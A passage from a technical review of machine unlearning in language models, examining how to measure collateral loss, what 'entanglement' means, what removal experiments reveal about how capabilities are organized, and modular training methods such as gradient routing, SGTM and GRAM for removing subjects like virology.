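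Researchers should decide how much collateral loss they will accept before looking at the scores, and make sure their tests can detect a loss of that size. Suppose unlearning changes whether a model is right on 10 percent of the questions, half in each direction. On a subject with 100 questions, the standard error of the change in score is $\sqrt{0.10/100}$, or about 3.2 points, so a measured change of zero would be compatible with a real loss of 6 points. Narrowing that to 1 point would take about 3,800 questions. Most MMLU subjects are far too small for this, so finding that the virology score "did not fall" on 166 questions would be only weak evidence that the model lost no virology knowledge.

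These checks look for unwanted changes, but they don't establish that the target knowledge is gone (condition M1). Hu and colleagues tested whether it was gone by fine-tuning unlearned models on harmless text that did not contain the answers. After gradient ascent, Zephyr's answers to the forget questions reproduced 12 percent of the original model's answers. Fine-tuning on related text raised this to 31 percent, and even 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, meaningless filler text, raised it to 15 percent. Some of the knowledge had evidently survived, so the target score overstated how much had been removed.

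### Inferring what the intervention changed

All the checks above start from a target the researcher has chosen, but Eaton and Murphy, in *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, treat the targets as unknown and infer them from the data. Their causal graph has a lower layer of ordinary variables and an upper layer with one on/off variable for each intervention. An intervention can have arrows to any number of ordinary variables, and it is fat-handed if it has several. The program learns these arrows together with those among the ordinary variables.

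For each variable, the program compares two explanations. If the intervention did not touch the variable, one set of parameters $\theta$ should describe both the untreated data $D_0$ and the treated data $D_1$. If it did, each needs parameters of its own. The evidence for a direct effect is the ratio

$$\frac{\int p(D_0\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta \;\int p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int p(D_0\mid\theta)\,p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

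For example, if 8 of 10 untreated models and 2 of 10 treated models pass a test, and every pass rate was equally likely beforehand, the ratio is about 16, which favours an effect. If 5 of 10 pass in both groups, the ratio is about 0.5, which mildly favours no effect. Separate pass rates for the two groups always fit at least as well as a shared rate, but integrating over the possible rates penalizes the extra flexibility.

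This example leaves out the variable's causes. When a variable has causes, $\theta$ describes how it depends on them, which lets the method distinguish direct damage from knock-on effects. Suppose that vaccine knowledge depends on virology, and unlearning lowers both. If vaccine scores are about as low as expected for any model with so little virology knowledge, the program can attribute the loss to virology. If they are lower than that, it adds an arrow from the intervention to vaccines. In the earlier worked example, losses of 30, 10 and 11 points were compatible with both explanations because we didn't know how vaccine knowledge depends on virology.

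Eaton and Murphy tried the method on measurements of signalling proteins in cells, which experimenters had disturbed. Models that learned the targets fitted the data better than models that assumed each intervention was perfect, perhaps because the interventions were less precise than their designers had expected. A better fit doesn't show that the inferred targets are correct, but the method did correctly identify known targets of genetic mutations in leukaemia data. In simulations, it recovered the causal structure almost as well as if the targets had been known. Their published 2007 paper extends an exact algorithm to the same problem, so that the program can calculate the probability of each arrow instead of estimating it by random search.

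Applying this to language models would require several things that unlearning studies don't yet provide. The first is a set of models whose virology and vaccine scores vary. Identical copies of one model all score the same, so they can't show how vaccine knowledge normally depends on virology. Different models would vary, but their general ability would confound the comparison again. Many copies of one model, each altered slightly in a different way, would be a safer source of variation.

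The program would also need a range of interventions with different side effects. *PreUnlearn* comes closest, with 100 removals per method and model, each evaluated on every topic. But it ran each removal once, and Ko and colleagues found that results varied widely between similar runs. A realistic model would therefore have to allow the same procedure to affect different targets each time it is run.

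The hardest requirement to meet may be that each intervention leaves some variables alone. Eaton and Murphy assume that an intervention's effects are local, even if nobody knows which variables it targets. If it targets every variable, the treated and untreated data can't be pooled for any of them, and we learn nothing from the treated models about how the untreated ones work. Gradient ascent may break this assumption, since it raised perplexity even on distant topics in both models that *PreUnlearn* tested, so gentler methods would be a better place to start.

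The graph can't contain loops, even though virology and genetics may well support each other, and its variables shouldn't include both a total and its parts. Each ability would need its own test, preferably in more than one format. Otherwise, the program could report damage to multiple-choice skill as direct damage to every subject.

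## Entanglement as an explanation of collateral loss

Entanglement is the usual explanation for why unlearning or editing a model damages some abilities and not others. On this account, the damaged abilities shared structure with the target, so the procedure couldn't remove the target without disturbing them. Researchers use the word "entanglement" for at least three different things.

### Three meanings of entanglement

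Sometimes entanglement means that two sets of texts overlap in content, because they mention the same people or state the same facts. A researcher can measure this overlap without a model, for instance by counting how often two names appear in the same article.

Entanglement can also mean that a model represents the two sets similarly. A text's representation is the list of activations it produces, usually at one of the last layers, and two texts are close if their lists are similar. Two articles may be closer together in one model than in another, even if both models were trained on the same articles.

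Entanglement can also mean that the model relies on the same weights for the forget set and the retain set. The product of two gradients in Kim and colleagues' formula is one measure of this. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a weight can be important to the forget set without being specific to it. In that case, a method that changes the weights most important to the forget set will also damage retained examples that depend on them.

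Two texts can overlap in one of these three ways without overlapping in the others. A paper on smallpox and a poem about grief share almost no content, and their representations may be far apart, but the model probably processes the grammar of both with many of the same weights. A newspaper report and a laboratory protocol may name the same virus and still produce very different activations. Similar keys guarantee spillover in a ROME edit because the editor changes a single matrix, but similarity does not guarantee spillover when the whole network can change.

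Many descriptions of entanglement include the loss it is supposed to explain. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes retained samples as strongly correlated with the forget set and "thus particularly vulnerable" to damage. The claim that this correlation makes them vulnerable needs testing. If researchers called samples entangled *because* they got worse after unlearning, it would be true by definition that entangled samples get worse. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* avoids this by using one term for the overlap in representations and another for the resulting damage.

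The safest measures of entanglement are taken from the model before any unlearning or editing. Gradient overlap is a borderline case. It directly gives the predicted loss for one small step of gradient ascent, so finding that the two agree only confirms the calculus. Gradient overlap would be a real prediction of the loss from RMU or a long run.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use a measure that would be circular as evidence. To decide how many neighbours of the forget set matter, they apply one step of gradient ascent to a copy of the model and check which groups of retained examples it then does worse on. This is a sensible way to design a method, but it would be no surprise if the model did worse on the same groups in the full run.

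### The Entanglement Score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measure closeness of representations with an Entanglement Score:

$$ES = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $R$ is the retain set, $S$ is the forget set, and $\phi_i$ is the model's representation of example $i$ just before the output layer. $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the mean representations of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the mean over all the examples. The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their means are.

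Suppose each representation is a single number, with the retained examples at 0 and 2 and the forget examples at 8 and 10. Each group has a spread of 1, and the group means, 1 and 9, are both 4 away from the overall mean of 5. The score is $2/16$, or 0.125. If the forget examples move to 2 and 4, the spreads stay the same but the means become 1 and 3, and the score rises to $2/1 = 2$.

The score can miss a clear separation because it compares only means. With retained examples at 0 and 10 and forget examples at 4 and 6, both means are 5, so the score is infinite even though the two sets don't mix.

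Zhao and colleagues tested image classifiers, not language models. They ranked the training pictures by distance from the overall mean and built forget sets of 3,000 pictures from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the low, medium and high sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. These scores are much larger than those in the example above, partly because the spread adds up over many dimensions.

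They judged each method by how closely its result matched a model retrained without the forget set. If $d$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two models, their "tug-of-war" score is

$$(1-d_{\text{forget}})(1-d_{\text{retain}})(1-d_{\text{test}})$$

so a perfect match scores 1. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for low, medium and high entanglement. Random labels trains the model on wrong answers for the forget set, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most to that set.

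| Method | Tug-of-war | Accuracy on retained pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944, 0.928, 0.759 | 100.0, 100.0, 100.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.929, 0.887, 0.766 | 99.9, 96.5, 97.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.944, 0.939, 0.920 | 100.0, 100.0, 99.9 |
| Random labels | 0.767, 0.663, 0.443 | 95.4, 92.2, 91.9 |
| SalUn | 0.783, 0.656, 0.618 | 91.4, 96.2, 100.0 |

Every method did worse on the high set than on the low set, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that entanglement makes unlearning harder. But the tug-of-war score also fell for the original model, which can't have suffered collateral loss because nobody had changed it. It fell because retraining makes more difference on the high set, where a retrained model classifies only 77.3 percent of examples correctly, compared with 95.1 percent on the low set.

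Accuracy on retained pictures is a better measure of collateral loss. It fell by 3.5 points from the low set to the high set under random labels, hardly changed under SCRUB and rose under SalUn. Zhao and colleagues suspect that teaching a model a wrong answer for one picture also spoils its answers for close neighbours. That is consistent with the result for random labels, but SalUn scored poorly on the high set mostly because it forgot too much. Its accuracy on the forget set was 40.7 percent, far below that of the retrained model.

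The three forget sets also differ in memorization, which Zhao and colleagues define as how much more likely a model is to classify a picture correctly if that picture was in its training data. Memorization averaged 0.08 in the low set, 0.13 in the medium set and 0.39 in the high set. They also found that memorized examples are harder to unlearn with most methods. They show that memorization and entanglement are distinct, since each set contains pictures at every level of memorization. But the experiment did not hold memorization constant, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty was due to entanglement.

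### Changing the model instead of the data

A cleaner experiment would keep the forget set the same and change how entangled it is inside the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) attempted this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using six language models of 254 million parameters each. They divided English Wikipedia into a forget set of biology articles, an "adjacent" set of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and a retain set of everything else. They trained all six models on all three sets, but left the adjacent articles out of unlearning and used them to test for damage.

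In each layer, they reserved the weights of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Their training procedure, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), lets biology articles update only these reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual.

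The six models were trained with SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training and by the ordinary method before that. Wybitul and colleagues compared each model's final-layer representations of biology articles with those of other articles, using a version of the Entanglement Score and two other measures of distance. The representations were further apart on all three measures as the share of SGTM rose, with the largest change between 40 and 60 percent. The researchers took these measurements before unlearning, so they did not define entanglement by the loss it was meant to explain.

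They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, concentrating on words the model predicts confidently, and trains on retained text at the same time. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) lowers

$$\text{loss on retained text} - \lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|\theta|}\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights. It pushes the weights away from where they started while keeping performance on retained text. The third method was RMU.

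To compare the methods fairly, they measured the damage to retained text once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, an increase of about half in perplexity. They tried four to six settings per method, ran each with five random seeds, and used the best trade-offs.

| Method | Retain cost of the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | Models split into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures |
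| WDR | About 1.3 times | Margins of error overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | The 20 percent model did as well as the least entangled ones |

The effect may be smaller under WDR because its loss doesn't use biology text and so doesn't target biology. The fourfold effect under RMU is a multiple of a very small number, since RMU raised the loss on retained text only about a hundredth as much as WDR did. On the adjacent articles, the most entangled model was again damaged about four times as much under WGA, but there was no clear order under RMU. All of this damage was measured as a change in the loss on text, which doesn't show how many points the models would have lost on a test such as MMLU.

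This experiment rules out the confound in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, because all six models had the same training articles and forget set. It is good causal evidence that how a model is trained affects how much collateral loss unlearning later causes. Whether entanglement explains the effect depends on whether SGTM changed anything else that affects this loss.

SGTM almost certainly changes more than how close the representations are. It is designed to make a group of weights specialize, so it also changes where the model stores biology. Unlearning may do less damage when biology is stored in a few dedicated weights, even if the representations stay equally close. SGTM also trains the rest of the model to work without those weights, which resembles what unlearning later does to it. Either change could reduce collateral loss independently of how close the representations are, which would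 violate Woodward's condition M4.

How much this matters depends on what entanglement means. If it means shared weights, then giving biology its own weights is part of the intended change. If it means close representations, which Wybitul and colleagues measured, the same change is a side effect and the intervention was fat-handed. They acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, and they describe it broadly as shared representations, pathways or parameters. Their results support a claim about entanglement in this broad sense better than a claim about any one of the three.

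Wybitul and colleagues also compared adjacent articles with retained articles as a control. SGTM treats the two alike, so the distance between them should have stayed roughly constant, but it grew about a quarter to a third as much as the distance between biology and retained articles did. They suspect this happened because adjacent articles contain some biology.

The main evidence for entanglement is that, under WGA, collateral loss fell most between the 40 and 60 percent models, where the representations also separated most. But biology might also have moved into its reserved weights most abruptly there. Only one model was trained at each level, so chance differences between training runs could matter too, and repeating the unlearning five times wouldn't reveal them. A training method that separated the representations without concentrating biology in a few weights would allow a much stronger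 test.

### Entanglement among the facts to be forgotten

Content overlap gives less consistent results. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied questions about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a graph that links names appearing together in the source texts. A question's entanglement score is

$$\sum_n \text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

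where $n$ runs over the names in the question, $\text{freq}(n)$ counts how often each one occurs, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between it and the nearest prominent figure. A question that names one prominent figure and one person two links away scores $1 + 0.72 = 1.72$. The score depends only on the wording and the graph, so it is the same for every model.

Shah and colleagues tested four models on both subjects, which gave eight combinations. Before unlearning, the models answered questions with high scores correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after WHP, a method that trains a model to replace the targeted facts with generic text. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they became negative in all eight combinations, between −0.14 and −0.25.

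If gradient ascent had suppressed every answer equally, the correlation should have moved toward zero without changing sign. Shah and colleagues suggest that highly connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. The same mechanism could explain collateral loss, but their results are about recall of the *targeted* facts, and they measured connections between names, not between weights. A correlation of −0.25 also accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in recall.

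To test causation, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to change the score without changing their meaning, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. After WHP, raising low scores increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69, and lowering high scores reduced it from 0.74 to 0.12. After gradient ascent, raising low scores reduced recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering high scores increased it from 0.37 to 0.62. They take this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference.

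The rewriting is an intervention, but it changes the question, not the model's knowledge. Naming another character may also give the model a clue to the answer, which would make the intervention fat-handed. The results for gradient ascent are also hard to reconcile with the correlation. Before the rewriting, models recalled the answers to high-scoring questions more often than those to low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), while a negative correlation predicts the opposite.

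The same problem arises in another of their experiments, where asking questions in the voice of an authority raised the average entanglement score. After gradient ascent, it also raised recall in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 points. It therefore isn't yet clear that entanglement causes the reversal.

### Why nearby knowledge loses more

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied collateral loss directly in a language model. For each retained item, they measured how far its representation was from the forget set and how much wording the model's answers before and after unlearning had in common. Answers changed more for items closer to the forget set.

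This is a correlation across items, and something else that varies with closeness could explain it. For example, nearby items may mention the same people as the forget set. Xu and colleagues also begin by training the model to refuse questions about the forget set, so some of the changed answers to similar questions may be refusals.

Xu and colleagues cite a theory by Dolgova and Stich that predicts this pattern in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from a representation $x$. Gradient ascent on one forget example $x_f$ increases the error on that example at every step. The error on another example $x_q$ changes only to the extent that the two representations overlap, and after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ it is

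$$r_q(T) = r_q(0) + \frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\left[(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1\right]r_f(0)$$

where $r_q(0)$ and $r_f(0)$ are the original errors.

If $x_f$ has length 1, five steps of size 0.1 make the bracket about 1.49. The error added to another example is then 0.89 times the forget example's original error if their overlap is 0.6, and 0.45 times if it is 0.3. The added error can make an individual prediction better or worse. With a lot of data these effects nearly cancel on average, and the expected rise in squared loss is proportional to $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$, so doubling the overlap quadruples the expected rise.

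Dolgova and Stich measure this damage relative to a model retrained without the forget example, so a change that retraining would also have caused does not count as collateral loss.

They also analyse a simple classifier that learns random labels for the forget set while training on all the retained examples. In the limit, training on the retained examples can completely repair the damage to those examples, but not necessarily to similar examples outside the retain set, so a perfect score on the retain set doesn't rule out that damage.

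Their experiments on image classifiers show how well an average can hide this. They used influence unlearning to remove half the pictures of couches from a classifier with 100 categories. Its overall test accuracy was 71.5 percent, close to the 72.1 percent of a retrained model, but its accuracy on new pictures of couches was 32.0 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for the retrained model.

The theory supports only the general pattern of Xu and colleagues' finding. It covers linear models under gradient ascent and random labels, whereas Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes a language model's answers. They also found that nearer items lose more, but they didn't test whether the damage grows with the square of the overlap.

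Xu and colleagues then used the pattern to reduce the damage, by training more often on the retained items closest to the forget set. This raised the score on neighbouring questions from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting barely changed. Both improved scores were still well below the original model's 87.6, although MMLU was within 0.3 points of its original value. The extra practice on nearby items helped, but this doesn't show that closeness caused the original loss. Giving distant items the same extra practice would be a useful comparison.

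Closeness may predict where collateral loss falls better than it predicts how large the loss is. All the methods in the couch experiment started from the same kind of classifier and removed the same share of couch pictures, so entanglement was much the same for each. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the retained couch pictures by 33.1 points. Dolgova and Stich's method, which replaces random labels with the predictions of a small model trained on nearby retained pictures, lowered it by 2.2 points.

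## What collateral loss can show about how capabilities are organized

Suppose unlearning virology lowers a model's score by 30 points on a virology test, 10 on a medicine test and 2 on a law test. At least four accounts of the model could explain these losses.

Collateral loss may occur because the model's capabilities are separate but the procedure is too imprecise to remove one without damaging the others. The capabilities may instead be distinct but share representations, for example of cells and infections. All three tests may draw on one general ability, which unlearning reduced. Or the overlap may be an accident of training that different training could change.

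| Account | Losses it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate capabilities, blunt tool | Depend on the method, and shrink as methods become more precise | The same losses under methods with different side effects |
| Distinct capabilities, shared representations | Largest for whatever the model represents most like the target | Losses unrelated to similarity measured beforehand |
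| One general ability | Fall in fixed proportions, whatever the target | Removals that lower the scores in different proportions |
| Arrangement produced by training | Differ between models trained differently on the same texts | The same losses however the model was trained |

The general-ability account makes the most exact prediction. If test $i$ draws on general ability $g$ with strength $\lambda_i$, a removal that lowers $g$ by $\Delta g$ lowers the score on that test by $\lambda_i\,\Delta g$ points. The three losses would always be in the ratio 15 to 5 to 1. Unlearning law would have to lower the virology score by 15 points for every point it lowered the law score, which is hard to believe.

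The other accounts are harder to tell apart. Losses that shrink with distance from the target could come from shared representations, or from an imprecise method such as RMU, which also disturbs how the model processes text that resembles the forget set. If every score falls by a similar amount, the model may have lost general ability or just become worse at choosing a letter from A to D. Studying one model can't show whether its shared representations were inevitable, because that depends on what other training would have produced. Answering that question requires comparisons like those between Wybitul and colleagues' six models, which learned from the same articles by different procedures.

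### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long tried to infer how abilities are organized from what brain injuries impair. In a single dissociation, an injury impairs one ability and spares another. This doesn't show that the two abilities are separate, because the impaired task may be harder. If virology questions require 60 units of general ability and medicine questions require 30, a model that drops from 70 units to 50 will fail the virology questions but still pass the medicine questions.

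In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Difficulty alone can't easily explain both patients, so neuropsychologists have often concluded that the two abilities rely on separate systems. For a language model, the equivalent would be one removal that lowers performance on virology but not medicine, and another that does the reverse.

Unlearning studies have rarely tested both directions. Li and colleagues unlearned physics and tested mathematics, but not the reverse. *PreUnlearn* did test both directions, by removing each of 10 topics and testing the others. But gradient ascent lowered Llama's performance nearly as much on the other topics as on the targeted one, so the topics hardly dissociated.

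Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that even a double dissociation can come from a single process. In an invented example, scores on a hard test change only as general ability moves between 60 and 90, and scores on an easy test only as it moves between 20 and 50. A removal that takes a strong model from 90 to 60 lowers only the hard score. Another that takes a weak model from 50 to 20 lowers only the easy score, because it was already guessing on the hard test. Researchers can avoid this particular problem by starting both removals from copies of the same model.

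Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a reversed association, in which two scores move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. This can't happen if both scores depend on a single quantity and each always rises, or always falls, as that quantity increases.

The WMDP results for Zephyr-7B show a reversed association between hazardous biology and MMLU scores. Both scores fall from the original model to LLMU to SSD, but from SSD to SCRUB to CUT, biology keeps falling while MMLU rises. At least two things must therefore differ between these models, which counts against a single general ability behind both scores. It doesn't show that biology is separate from the rest of MMLU, because the two things could be hazardous knowledge and general damage.

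David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) gives a more direct warning, because he lesioned an artificial network whose workings he knew. The network read words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which help the network settle on an exact meaning, had the opposite effect. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words relied more on the clean-up because they had more features of meaning.

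Plaut also found that lesions of equal size in the same place could have quite different effects, so a researcher who picked out individual cases could be misled. Unlearning runs vary in a similar way, as Ko and colleagues found when they repeated runs with LLMU.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated computer chip one at a time as it ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong from starting but left the other two games working. Each of these transistors only helps carry out some simple operation, such as addition, that isn't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors.

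The chip experiment disabled exactly one transistor, but its results were misleading because "playing Donkey Kong" isn't one of the units the chip is built from. School subjects may not be the units a language model is built from either, in which case a perfectly precise deletion could still produce a misleading pattern of losses.

### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

One might hope to avoid these problems by finding where a model stores a fact before changing it. Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME this way, using a method called causal tracing. They garble the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". Then they copy activations from a normal run into the garbled run and see how much of the answer's probability returns:

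$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{garbled}}}{p_{\text{normal}}-p_{\text{garbled}}}$$

For this prompt, the normal probability is 0.923 and the garbled one is 0.001. If copying from a layer raised the garbled probability to 0.462, the result would be 0.5, which suggests that the layer carries a lot of information about the answer.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact helps in choosing where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

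These percentages may exaggerate how little tracing matters. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the high success rate also supports Hase and colleagues' main point, since ROME could rewrite facts at layers where tracing found little sign of them. They then matched the editing task more closely to tracing by training the edit to recover the *true* answer from a garbled subject. Success on this task was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

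An edit can therefore override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Collateral loss among neighbouring facts may then depend on which keys overlap at the edited layer, and editing the same fact at another layer could damage different neighbours.

A successful edit is also weak evidence of where an ability is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting those activations made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of shift at random heads often had no noticeable effect.

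That result is weaker evidence than it looks that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads, because the shifts came from a rule of thumb. When Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best possible edit at each location, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. Of the 24 single heads they also tried, 5 worked equally well on their own. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they might still have some special role in recognizing true answers.

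### How scores cluster across models

The general-ability account gets most of its support from comparisons between models. Factor analysis explains many test scores with a few hidden variables:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is a model's list of scores, $f$ contains its values on the hidden factors, $L$ gives how strongly each test depends on each factor, and $e$ is error. If every test depends strongly on the same factor, we might be inclined to call that factor general intelligence.

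Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72 percent of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns also reviews an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a similar factor in 591 models and called it "Artificial General Ability".

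Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. The evidence for this is mixed. Size explained 47 percent of the variation in the factor, but after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation was still 0.48.

Kearns also reports that the dominant factor disappears in a statistical model that includes size. But that model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit of 100 percent, and the rescaling is enough to remove the dominant factor. With rescaling alone, the three largest factors explained 41, 37 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Adding size made almost no difference, giving 41, 36 and 14 percent.

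The number of factors therefore depends partly on how researchers transform the scores. The sample may matter too, because many public models are modified copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most to reduce this redundancy, whereas Kearns removed only models with missing results.

Even if everyone agreed on the factors, they would describe differences between models, while a removal experiment tests how one model works internally. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on biology and 45, 65 and 85 on law, because each had more training than the last. The biology and law scores correlate perfectly across the models, but removing biology knowledge from the best model might still leave its law score at 85.

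Factor analysis can also miss an ability that every score depends on. If all models read English equally well, factor analysis can't detect reading ability because it doesn't vary between them, even though deleting it from any one model would lower all of that model's scores. Kearns accepts that the analysis is purely observational and suggests that later studies intervene on models directly.

Unlearning methods differed widely in how many MMLU points Zephyr-7B lost for each biology point it lost, so the available interventions don't support a single general factor. A general factor could still exist alongside more specific knowledge, and the methods could have damaged the two in different proportions.

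### Training a capability into a removable part

If entanglement is a product of training, a different kind of training should be able to reduce it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss to calculate how each activation should change. Gradient routing multiplies each step of that calculation by a chosen weight $\alpha$:

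$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is an activation and the sum runs over the activations $u$ that $v$ feeds into. With $\alpha = 1$ everywhere, this is ordinary training. Setting $\alpha = 0$ on a connection prevents the network from learning from a particular text or image through that connection.

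Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A decoder trained only on the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained on one group of digits normally learns features that also work well for the other, so training had separated representations that the network would otherwise share.

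Separating virology from everything else in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters was harder. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word parts, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small set of units, then deleted the units. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion initially did more damage to the text it was meant to spare. They repaired some of this damage with a little training on web text, then tried to restore the virology with two examples. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. The deletion became selective only after the repair, which was itself an intervention.

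Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the version called SGTM that Wybitul and colleagues later used. SGTM removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia but slowed learning elsewhere, equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 percent of the computation. The removal also lasted longer than RMU's, since further training on biology took 350 steps to return the model to the level of an ordinary one, compared with 50 after RMU.

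For comparison, Shilov and colleagues trained a model without the biology articles. It did better than the ordinary model on general topics, because it spent more of its training on them, but worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment. An imprecise unlearning method can't explain these losses, since nothing was removed from the trained model. Training on biology articles evidently helps a model with neighbouring subjects, so some loss in those subjects may be unavoidable even with a perfect method.

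The largest test so far comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the shared core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. In a model with 800 million parameters, switching modules off gave results close to those of separate models that had never trained on the subjects concerned. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module up gradually from 0 to 1, which restored its subject to the ordinary level without changing performance on the core texts.

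That is close to the surgical dose-response experiment that unlearning studies lack, but it has two weaknesses. First, training on texts about the four subjects also updated the core about half the time, so the modules never held all of the model's knowledge of those subjects. Second, performance on the core texts is averaged over web pages, code and scientific papers, which could hide a loss in a neighbouring subject such as medicine, much as an overall MMLU score hides a loss in virology.

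An earlier GRAM experiment with children's stories shows how much remains shared. Roland and colleagues report losses as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With the relevant module off, the model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines. Even a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, because predicting them mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

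For the dual-use subjects, the compute ratio on excluded topics fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both when GRAM was used and when models never saw the topics. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which carries over to every topic, while larger models learn more that is specific to each topic. If so, general ability may account for more of a small model's performance than of a large one's, and collateral losses measured in small models may be a poor guide to losses in larger ones.

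These experiments make it hard to argue that the subjects themselves determine how entangled capabilities are in an ordinary model. They don't show that an ordinary model already contains separate capabilities that a better tool could target. Cloud and colleagues also point out that removing a capability may *necessarily* harm others entangled with it, and they claim only that routing can reduce that harm.

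### Whether models have capabilities at all

All four accounts assume that a capability is something inside the model. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity also assumes this, because it requires the measured attribute to exist and to cause the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks this requirement is too strong for language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways we associate with reasoning in people.

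A realist could reply that researchers are already finding the internal mechanisms, but Freiesleben answers that those found so far are narrow, such as mechanisms for facts about Paris or for addition, and don't amount to reasoning. A stricter realist could accept that models have no such attributes and conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

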